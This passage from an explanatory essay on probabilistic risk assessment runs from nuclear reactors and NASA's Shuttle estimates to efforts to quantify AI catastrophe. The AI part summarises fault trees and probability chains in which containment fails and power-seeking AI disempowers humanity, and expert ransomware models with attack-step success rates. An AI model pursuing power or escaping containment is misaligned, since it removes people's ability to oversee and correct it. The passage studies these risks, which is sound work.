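| Adding fires and EPRI's earthquake estimates | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 37,000 |
| Adding fires and Livermore's earthquake estimates | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The NUREG-1150 figures are means, which tend to be higher than medians, so the comparison with the 1975 figures is rough. But the second and last rows for Peach Bottom differ by a factor of more than twenty. The hazards that analysts had found hardest to quantify made up most of the risk.

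Analysts now divide a PRA into three levels. Level 1 estimates the frequency of core damage, Level 2 the release of radioactivity, and Level 3 the harm to people and property. In 2011 the NRC began a Level 3 PRA project for the two older reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Unlike the studies of single reactors, it also covers the site's spent fuel and accidents that affect more than one source of radioactivity, as happened at Fukushima.

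In everyday regulation, the NRC uses PRA mostly to decide what deserves attention. It colour-codes inspectors' findings by how much the fault raised the probability of core damage. Green means an increase of less than 1 in a million, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red anything higher. Plants with more serious findings get more inspections. According to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026), 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the top performance category for 2025, so they needed only baseline inspections.

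Plant owners can also use PRA to support changes to their licences, under guidance the NRC first issued in 1998. The agency still has to judge absolute frequencies. In May 2026 it released its final evaluation of an EPRI report that estimates how often pressurised water reactors will lose coolant (NRC, *Issuance of Final Safety Evaluation for EPRI Technical Report 3002023895*, 2026). Rasmussen's team needed the same kind of estimate to start its event trees.

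## What happened to NASA's estimates

The Space Shuttle allows a much clearer comparison between estimates and outcomes than nuclear reactors do. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, or about one in 68 flights. Challenger was lost during launch in January 1986 and Columbia during reentry in February 2003. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers had put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight.

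### The Apollo calculation

NASA's distrust of PRA goes back to the Moon programme. As the story goes, General Electric calculated that the chance of landing a man on the Moon was "less than 5%". NASA's administrator felt the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work.

Writers on risk often repeat this claim, but the evidence for it is thin. Bedford and Cooke's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (2001) and Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* both take it from *The Space Shuttle*, a magazine article by Bell and Esch (1989) published twenty years after the first Moon landing. Jones attributes the calculation to NASA, while Bedford and Cooke attribute it to General Electric. Neither cites the calculation itself, so it isn't clear which failures it covered or whether "success" meant one mission or the whole programme.

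If the figure was a forecast for each mission, it was far too low. Astronauts landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts. With a 5% chance of success each time, the probability of at least six landings would be about 1 in 10 million.

*Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) gives a likely reason for Apollo's low estimates of mission success. Apollo's analysts allowed for uncertainty by choosing a cautious failure probability for every subsystem, and the effect compounded. Suppose a mission needs 100 subsystems to work. If each works 99.9% of the time, the mission succeeds about 90% of the time. An analyst who cautiously enters 97% for each subsystem would estimate a mission success rate of 4.8%.

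Bedford and Cooke put more weight on politics. NASA said it objected to numerical safety goals because managers would treat subjective numbers as facts, but Bedford and Cooke think its real worry was that publishing such high failure probabilities would threaten the space programme. Both explanations could be true. In 1969 a NASA task group had suggested goals for the Shuttle, including a chance of death or injury of no more than 1% per mission. NASA did not adopt them, and the Shuttle's eventual record of 1.5% would have missed the 1% goal.

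NASA relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis. An engineer considers how each component could fail and records what the failure would do to the vehicle. Any single failure that could destroy the vehicle and that designers cannot eliminate goes on a critical items list.

This method finds weak points but doesn't estimate how likely they are to fail. A part whose failure would destroy the Shuttle goes in the top category even if it almost never breaks, while several unreliable parts that back each other up go in a lower one, even if a shared cause could easily disable them all. Pilot studies after Challenger found that items below the top category could contribute as much as 30% of the total risk. NASA's review after the accident lengthened the list from 2,369 items to 4,686, which would not have made it easier to decide what to fix first.

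### One in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on Challenger, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

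Flight experience could not support that estimate. The Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last flight. By the rule of three, that record shows only that the risk of a loss was probably below 1 in 8 per flight.

Solid rockets had a much longer flight record. Two large solid-fuel boosters lifted each Shuttle for the first two minutes of flight, and Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-rocket flights had failed. Feynman thought this rate was too pessimistic for the Shuttle because it included the first few flights of new designs, when engineers were still finding mistakes. He suggested a failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature rockets, and perhaps below 1 in 100 with special care over parts and inspection. He doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000.

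Other people had made similar estimates before the accident. NASA planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a probe to Jupiter that carried plutonium, so it had to consider what would happen if a launch failed. Here are the booster estimates side by side:

| Source | Chance that one booster fails | How the estimate was made |
|---|---|---|
| Range safety officer | 1 in 24 | Record of all earlier solid rockets |
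| Feynman, mature rockets | 1 in 50 | Same record, allowing for early design errors |
| Feynman, with special care | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | Judgement about parts and inspection |
| US Air Force study, 1983 | About 1 in 70 | Quantitative study giving 1 in 35 per launch, split between two boosters |
| First study for Galileo | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | NASA's judgement, in place of a recorded rate of about 1 in 40 |
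| Johnson Space Center | 1 in 100,000 | NASA's internal safety analysis |

According to Jones, an Air Force review criticized the first Galileo study for collecting failure data and then disregarding it, "apparently per sponsor direction". The reviewers thought the boosters' record suggested a failure rate of about 1 in 100. Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe the same practice more generally, saying that NASA required analysts to use its own experts' opinions as data. Those experts put booster failure at 1 in 100,000 without formally analyzing the system. Early studies that used such figures estimated that NASA would lose a Shuttle about once in several thousand flights.

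NASA argued that the record of earlier rockets could be set aside because they had carried no crew. The Shuttle did carry one, so NASA claimed that "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He also noticed that NASA had rejected historical failure rates while appealing to its own history of success.

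The argument has some merit, because engineers take more care over a rocket that carries people, and Feynman allowed for that. But his allowance improved the figure for mature rockets by a factor of two or somewhat more, while the Johnson Space Center's figure was 2,000 times better than the one for mature rockets. NASA had no data to justify the rest of the improvement.

One of the 50 boosters on the first 25 flights failed and destroyed Challenger. One failure in 50 is about six times as likely if the true rate was 1 in 100 per booster as if it was 1 in 1,000, and about 600 times as likely as if it was 1 in 100,000. NASA then redesigned the boosters, and none of the 220 that flew afterwards caused the loss of a shuttle. A single failure can't establish the rate, but the record of older rockets was clearly a better guide than the managers' judgement.

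Jones argues that abandoning risk analysis after Apollo was the fundamental cause of the Challenger accident, because nobody calculated the risk of the Shuttle's design. But NASA had a quantitative estimate of 1 in 35 three years before the accident and rejected it, so it might have rejected another one too.

### Warnings from earlier flights

Challenger broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in one booster. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to prevent this, but they had caused problems for years. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists problems sealing in the boosters' gas on 14 of the 24 earlier flights.

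These were precursors, but NASA treated them as evidence of safety. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring could be cut a full radius deep before it failed, so officials said there was a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed. If a crack runs a third of the way through a bridge beam under its expected load, the design has failed, and the bridge has no safety factor of three.

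Officials also had a mathematical model in which erosion increased as the 0.58 power of the heat reaching the rubber. The exponent came from fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of the measurements were twice the fitted value, so erosion could easily be double the prediction even if the rest of the model was correct.

Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite work by Kaplan, who showed that a Bayesian analysis of the near misses could have indicated a much higher failure probability before Challenger flew.

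Feynman made a rough estimate for the Shuttle's three main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights, with perhaps 16 serious failures. Thirteen came in the first half and three in the second, so engineers were evidently fixing the faults. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this meant 1 chance in 500 per engine per mission. Some failures would not destroy the Shuttle, so he took 1 in 500 as a rough minimum for the three engines together, before adding the risk from problems that engineers knew about but had not solved.

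The manufacturer's engineers estimated the risk from the engines at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and management again claimed 1 in 100,000. No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle, but there were too few flights to show which estimate was right. In 2009, NASA's PRA put the risk from the engines at about 1 in 650 per mission. Feynman's short calculation had come close to that figure, probably because he included a term for faults that nobody had found yet.

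### The later Shuttle assessments

NASA began to accept PRA after Challenger, though slowly. Some managers thought a full study too expensive, or Bayesian probabilities too subjective. The main estimates for the whole vehicle were:

| Date | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight | What the estimate covered |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | 1 in 78 | Ascent only, for the Galileo launch |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | All phases of flight, with some components and outside hazards left out |
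| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Another study of limited scope |
| 2005 | About 1 in 100 | Provisional figure for the first flight after Columbia |
| 2006 | 1 in 67 | Fuller model, without the safety improvements made after Columbia |
| 2009 | 1 in 85 | Same model, with those improvements |

The figures for 1995 and 1998 come from a chart in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). The chart dates the 1995 figure to 1985, but this appears to be a mistake, because Paté-Cornell and Dillon describe a 1995 study with a range of 1 in 76 to 1 in 230. The 1995 study was the first attempt to cover a whole mission, and it used methods from the nuclear industry. To save money, the analysts assumed that some components added negligible risk. They also left out some outside hazards, such as micrometeoroids hitting anything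 other than the heat-shield tiles.

In 1996 NASA's administrator asked the agency's own staff to take over the work and develop software for it. Several years later the software still could not build fault trees or properly handle common cause failures. Omissions in the analysis may therefore explain the drop in estimated risk to 1 in 234 as much as any improvement in the Shuttle does.

The Columbia accident reversed the trend. In July 2005, NASA put the risk of the next flight at more than twice its pre-accident estimate, according to *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (Broad, 2005). The fuller model of 2006 raised the estimate again. The largest single risk in that model was debris striking the heat shield during launch, the cause of the Columbia accident.

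Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, attributed the improvement by 2009 to reduced foam loss from the fuel tank, inspection and repair of the heat shield in orbit, and plans to rescue a stranded crew. Together these cut the risk from launch debris from 1 in 250 to 1 in 840, which accounts for almost nine tenths of the fall in the total risk. Micrometeoroids and orbital debris became the largest risk, at 1 in 277. That risk would have roughly doubled after new tests showed that the wing's leading edge was weaker than engineers had thought, but inspection, repair and rescue offset the increase.

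Hamlin and colleagues say that their result agrees closely with two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model's builders knew about both accidents and two losses are too few to measure a rate well. The standard 90% interval for two losses in 135 flights runs from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 22, so every estimate in the table is consistent with the record. The management figure of 1 in 100,000 is inconsistent with it, because at that rate the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would be about one in a million.

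The 1995 estimate, 1 in 131 per flight, is a fairer test because it came before the loss of Columbia. The Shuttle flew nearly 70 more times after the estimate, and Columbia was the only loss. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one loss in those flights was about 40%. The record is therefore consistent with the estimate, but it would also be consistent with a risk several times higher.

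Hamlin and colleagues' range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 also looks too narrow, with an error factor of about 1.4. The Lewis Committee thought an error factor of 5 was too small for reactors. NASA had far more accident experience to work with, but its own best estimate had moved by a factor of more than three in eight years.

### How dangerous the first flights were

As the programme ended, NASA used its latest model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Analysts restored the original designs and procedures in the model but kept everything they had learned since. The estimated risk for the first flight was 1 in 12. A news report carried by collectSPACE gave slightly different figures from the same work, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16.

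These figures may be somewhat too high. They imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights, but NASA lost one. They also imply only about a 7% chance of completing the first 24 flights safely, which NASA did. NASA may have been lucky, but a model that includes two known accidents can also overstate how likely they were.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps, although engineers often expect risk to fall steadily as they gain experience. Risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and the large reductions came after the accidents. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut total risk by about 40%, and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

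Risk could also rise without anyone noticing. In the late 1990s, to comply with a regulation, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank. More foam then broke off and hit the Shuttle, which raised the total risk by about 80% in the retrospective model. At around the same time, NASA's published risk estimate fell from 1 in 131 to 1 in 234.

Benjamin and colleagues used the retrospective model to estimate how much of the early risk a good PRA would have identified. They lowered the risks from boosters and launch debris to modern values, as if the Challenger and Columbia accidents had not happened, and left the other risks unchanged. Just before Challenger's last flight, the full risk was about five times the reduced risk. If the full risk was 1 in 10, a careful PRA at the time would have given about 1 in 50.

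So management's figure was too low by a factor of about 10,000, and risks that people had missed or underrated account for a factor of only five. The remaining factor of 2,000 came from disregarding risks that a PRA could have found. This comparison slightly overstates what PRA could have done in 1986, because it assumes that an analyst then would have estimated everything else as well as NASA could 25 years later. Even so, incompleteness was a small part of the error in the 1 in 100,000 estimate.

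### The heat-shield tiles

One of NASA's most useful risk studies covered a single part of the Shuttle, the thousands of black tiles that protected its underside from the heat of re-entry. After several flights returned with damaged tiles, NASA asked Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck to find out which tiles mattered most. They completed the study in 1990.

They modelled a short accident sequence. A tile comes off, either because debris hits it or because its bond is weak. Neighbouring tiles may then come off. Heat may burn through the aluminium skin beneath, and may destroy something the Shuttle needs to land, such as a hydraulic line or fuel tank. The probability of each step varies across the vehicle, so the analysts divided the surface into zones and calculated the risk for each.

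They found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure. On average, a tile in that group was about 32 times as dangerous as one outside it. Inspectors could not give every tile the same attention before each flight, but they now knew which tiles to check first. Because the risk estimates for different zones shared many of the same inputs, the ranking of the zones could be correct even if the estimate of total risk had a fairly large error.

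The absolute estimate was less impressive. The study attributed about 10% of the Shuttle's total risk to the black tiles. If the total risk was 1 in 78 per flight, as in the Galileo study, the tiles contributed about 1 in 780. In NASA's 2006 model, the risk from launch debris alone was 1 in 250.

Only two tiles had come off in flight by the time of the study, and debris, probably insulating foam from the external fuel tank, had knocked off one of them. The analysts therefore treated foam from the tank as a danger to the heat shield. They also pointed out that the Marshall Space Flight Center managed the tank and the Kennedy Space Center managed the tiles, so the engineers who could stop foam from falling were not the ones who had to repair the damage.

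Thirteen years later, foam from the tank destroyed Columbia. It broke a hole in the front edge of the left wing, which had panels of reinforced carbon instead of tiles, and hot gas entered the wing during re-entry. The study had identified the source of the debris and the way it could destroy a Shuttle, but not the part that would fail. Inspectors would not have prevented the accident by following its ranking perfectly, but managers might have prevented it by taking the warning about foam seriously.

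### Limits for new spacecraft

NASA now sets limits on the probability of losing a crew when it orders a new spacecraft. For the private capsules that carry astronauts to the International Space Station, the limit is 1 in 270 for a 210-day mission. Micrometeoroids and debris were already the largest risk to a Shuttle on an 11-day mission, and a capsule is exposed to them for months.

By the rule of three, NASA would have to fly 810 missions without a loss to confirm that a spacecraft meets a limit of 1 in 270, so it has to rely heavily on PRA and may miss some risks. If a new capsule's PRA gives exactly 1 in 270 and the full risk is five times higher than that estimate, as it was for the Shuttle in 1986, the full risk is 1 in 54, which is worse than the Shuttle's record.

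Benjamin and colleagues propose leaving a margin for this. With a factor of five, a capsule would need a calculated risk of 1 in 1,350 to meet a limit of 1 in 270. The factor is hard to choose for a new vehicle because they can only measure it after a vehicle has had its accidents. They got about 10 for the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, about 3 for the American Atlas, and roughly 1 for Delta, whose designers had started from an older rocket called Thor and replaced the parts that failed. Choosing a factor for a new vehicle therefore means judging which older vehicle it most resembles.

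The same problem affects Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. Cross and Vesely report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets have failed more often on their early flights than PRAs predicted. They explain that a PRA usually describes a mature vehicle, after tests and flights have exposed many of its faults. For new rockets such as the Space Launch System, which carries Artemis crews, they start instead from the launch records of earlier vehicles, much as the range safety officer did for the Shuttle's boosters.

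Experience will correct those estimates only slowly. Benjamin and colleagues found that the chance of losing a vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed hidden faults as flights revealed them. A rocket that flies once a year would take about 40 years to halve its risk.

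## How AI catastrophe has been quantified so far

NASA could start its estimate for a new rocket from the launch records of older ones, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. Some analysts have therefore relied on judgement to put probabilities on human extinction. Others have estimated something smaller, the yearly damage from one type of cyberattack, because they have some figures to start from.

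### A fault tree without probabilities

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew an early fault tree for the subject. Their top event is a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The path begins with a "seed AI" that can improve itself again and again. Six conditions must all hold:

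1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
4. Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Preventing any one of the six conditions prevents the catastrophe. Barrett and Baum marked each condition only as true or false, because putting defensible numbers on them would have taken much more research.

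The tree's logic was also uncertain. In the part that covers safety measures, Barrett and Baum marked two gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether one failed measure would be enough to make the AI's goals unsafe. An engineer at Surry could have settled such a question by tracing the pipes. If two measures each fail independently with probability 0.3, the chance of unsafe goals is 9% when both must fail and 51% when either failure is enough. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the gate its own probability. If the two versions are equally likely, the chance in this example is 30%.

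Their account of containment is ambiguous in the same way. They write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the barriers around the finished superintelligence fail, but then explain that the AI has to get past both.

Several branches end in a catch-all such as "other seed AI" or "other failure". These make the tree formally complete, but an analyst assigning numbers would have to guess their probabilities. The tree is also designed to cover only catastrophes in which a self-improving AI takes control.

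### Carlsmith's six probabilities

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on a similar chain in a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

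| Condition | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
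| Nearly all of humanity loses power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate follows one path through an event tree, using his judgement in place of failure rates. He initially put the probability at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

The reviewers of the report disagreed far more widely, with estimates from 0.00002% to above 77%, a ratio of almost four million. Differences at each step compound, so they disagreed less about a typical step than that ratio suggests. Six steps with a probability of about 8% each would produce the lowest estimate, and six with about 96% each would produce the highest.

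Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave the highest estimate, objected to the multi-step format. He argued that most people hesitate to put any single step close to certainty, which makes the product too low. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. Apollo's analysts may have made the same mistake by using cautious figures for every subsystem. Soares also argued that a good outcome requires many things to go right. If an analyst lists six of those and gives each 90%, the chance of catastrophe comes out at 47%.

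Conditional probabilities should prevent this problem, but only if the analyst updates at every step. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to two views of the third, fourth and fifth conditions. The pessimistic view gives them probabilities of 70%, 95% and 70%, and the optimistic view gives them 10%, 35% and 10%. The averages are Carlsmith's figures of 40%, 65% and 40%, which lead to the same 5%. But if safe AI turns out to be much harder to build, the pessimistic view becomes much more likely. The next two probabilities should then be 88% and 67%, which raises the final answer to 12%.

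So the low answer comes from forgetting to update, and splitting the claim only gives the analyst more chances to forget. Estimating the same outcome again in two or three larger steps is a reasonable check. Splitting tends to lower an estimate when the parts are steps that must all happen, but it tends to raise the estimate when the parts are alternative causes, as it did in Fischhoff and colleagues' fault tree for a car.

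Carlsmith's figure also covers only one kind of AI catastrophe. It excludes, for example, an attack by a terrorist who used AI to make a biological weapon, so the total risk from AI must be higher than the risk of the kind he estimated.

### Forecasts of the whole outcome

Other researchers have skipped the steps and asked people for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were a mixture of subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them. The median forecasts for AI were:

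| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 12% | 2.1% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. In 2023 the institute tried again with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After eight weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The discussion clarified why the groups disagreed, but their medians still differed by a factor of more than 100.

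Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. This happened in July 2025, and both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all the questions with answers, however, the institute found that the groups were about equally accurate and that a person's accuracy was only weakly related to how much long-term risk they predicted, so the short-term record doesn't show whose extinction forecast to believe.

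A larger survey suggests that many such answers are not very stable. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another group of respondents gave a median of 10% for the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI, although a narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Some respondents gave very high figures, which raised the mean answer to the broader question to about 14%.

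### Bands instead of single numbers

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) asked how PRA would have to change to assess AI systems. Analysts can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators and transformers, but they cannot break a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

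Their framework is a procedure for an assessor to follow, with a workbook to record the results. To find hazards, the assessor works through four categories:

- capabilities, or what the system can do
- domain knowledge, such as biology or finance
- affordances, such as the tools and access available to the system
- impact domains, the parts of society that it could affect

The categories are an attempt to make the assessment complete. Developers usually test for a few well-known dangers, and the categories prompt an assessor to consider related ones as well. Rasmussen's team similarly listed every place in a reactor that held radioactivity, but an AI system's capabilities are much harder to list than a plant's fuel and tanks.

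The assessor then traces how each hazard might harm society, working both forward from the system and backward from the harm. For unauthorised access to sensitive information, for example, the assessor would use theory to list possible methods of attack and run tests to find out which work.

At the end of each path, the assessor chooses one band for likelihood and another for severity, and records the evidence and assumptions beside them. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer bands as wide as an order of magnitude because nobody has the data to support a precise figure. If an assessor puts an accident's yearly probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and its toll between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths, the expected toll is between 0.1 and 10 deaths a year. A single figure of one death a year would not show the reader this hundredfold range.

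The workbook combines the bands into a report card with overall risk levels. Wisakanto and colleagues intend these levels as absolute estimates, the kind that the Lewis Committee trusted least. Bands make the uncertainty easier to see, but the assessor still has to choose the right band.

### One ransomware model in detail

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, focused on cyberattacks, for which some data exist. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of attacks, ranging from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates the expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

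One model covers criminal groups of about ten people who attack small and medium-sized companies. They break in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, steal and encrypt the company's data, and demand a ransom. The analysts first estimated the risk if the criminals had no useful help from AI. They started with about 700 criminals and groups that rent ransomware from larger gangs, and assumed that 200 of these were groups of about this size. Of those 200, they estimated that 40% target such companies, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

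For the number of attempts, the analysts had three rough answers. Staff time would allow about 150 a year, records of past successes suggested 350, and a group that wanted one paid ransom a month would need 400. They chose 200. The success probabilities came from reports on cybercrime and expert review:

| Step | Most likely chance of success |
|---|---|
| Breaking in | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% |
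| Gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Mapping the network | 85% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% |
| Collecting data | 90% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% |
| Sending the data out | 85% |
| Encrypting the company's files | 80% |
| Getting the ransom | 30% |

Multiplying the first nine figures gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt becomes a completed attack, and including the chance that the victim pays lowers the result to 1.9%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each a year would therefore complete about 128 attacks and collect 38 ransoms. They would take in about $3.8 million, since such groups seek about $100,000 per ransom on average. The full model draws from the range around each figure instead of multiplying the most likely values, so its total will differ.

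The estimates are also inconsistent. They imply that each group would collect about four ransoms a year, but the analysts thought a group might need 12 to keep going. The estimates of 350 and 400 attempts assumed that about 10% of attacks succeed technically, but the table gives 6.4%. One of the better reasons to publish the steps is that nobody could find such problems from a forecast of 3% alone.

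### Adding AI to the model

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team asked experts to imagine criminals with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and to re-estimate each factor in the ransomware model. Nine of the 43 specialists they approached took part. Each had to give about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others and then revise them.

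Turning a benchmark score into a difficulty level is awkward because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best system on BountyBench at the time had solved five of the ranked tasks, in positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The analysts looked for the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than 113. That run ends at task 14, so they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones.

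A Bayesian network links the benchmark level to each factor. In this kind of diagram, the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. A computer repeatedly draws one expert's set of estimates and multiplies the factors, which preserves the disagreement between experts.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. A probability cannot exceed 1, so perfect technical success would multiply completed attacks by only 16, whereas the number of attackers can keep growing.

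Nine experts could not provide estimates for all nine risk models, so the analysts also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists. On the ransomware model, Claude's estimates of success probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are multiplied together, an estimator who is 70% too low on all three will underestimate the total by a factor of about 37. The human experts predicted a much larger rise in total risk than Claude did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

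Estimated risk was higher with the AI available in late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine models, and lower in the other two, which covered espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those of the original experts, which removed some of the high values and lowered the average, so at least part of the apparent drop is an artefact of the method.

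Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other specialists could point out which ones are wrong. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), acknowledges that high confidence in the overall result is difficult to reach. Expected losses from ransomware are also far below catastrophic scale, although the modeled attacks on power grids come closer.

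### Probabilities for crossing a threshold

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe how dangerous a model must be before they add safeguards or hold it back. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares their sections on cyberattacks. Most rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and contain no explicit probabilities. A few include other kinds of numbers. The startup Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and xAI defines a catastrophic event as one with over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of an attacker's productivity as a limit but later dropped it.

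Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that a model crosses a threshold. SaferAI's network follows one attack from beginning to end, while theirs represents the wider situation, including defences and how easily criminals can get the model. Their example threshold is a shift in attackers' methods that outpaces defenders or dramatically changes the threat. The analyst divides it into measurable variables, such as the volume of phishing emails, and fills in the probabilities from tests, incident reports and expert opinion.

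A network with two variables, and invented numbers, shows how the updating works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model can write phishing emails as well as an expert. If it can, the chance of crossing the threshold is 20%, and if it can't, the chance is 2%. The overall chance is

(0.3 × 0.2) + (0.7 × 0.02) = 7.4%.

The model is then tested and passes. Of models with the skill, 90% pass this test, and 20% of the others do too. The chance that the model has the skill therefore rises to 66%, and the chance that criminals cross the threshold rises to 14%. The analyst can also reason backward from the outcome. If criminals cross the threshold, the chance that the model had the skill is 81%, ignoring the test result.

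The number of probabilities a Bayesian network needs grows quickly. If a variable has five others pointing to it and each of those has four possible states, the analyst needs a separate set of probabilities for each of the 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Someone still has to decide whether a 14% chance is acceptable.

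### Checking a model before the catastrophe

Several of the people behind these methods later took part in a workshop of 22 experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) lists the unsolved problems that the workshop identified, including how to validate the models. A risk model is normally tested by comparing its predictions with what happened, but these models are meant to help prevent the events that would test them. Precursors might serve instead, but the records of near misses in AI are poor.

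The workshop suggested some partial tests. An analyst can vary each input across its plausible range and see whether the conclusions change. If the ranking of the most important factors stays the same, the model is at least consistent, though it could still be wrong. Experiments can check single steps. For example, researchers can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with a task and compare the result with the model's estimate before adding it to the model.

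Most current models treat their inputs as independent, and checking that assumption quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be linked and ten inputs have 45. Links are likely, since an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. This is the common cause problem again, because a single improvement in AI raises the chance of success at many steps at once.

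Jackson and colleagues also warn that using language models as experts is circular, because the systems providing the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed. They recommend listing every assumption and revising the risk model when an assumption fails, for example after the release of a much more capable AI. They favour building several different models of the same risk and checking whether they rank safety measures in the same order. The workshop did not settle how much validation a risk model needs before regulators can rely on it.

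### What the law asks for

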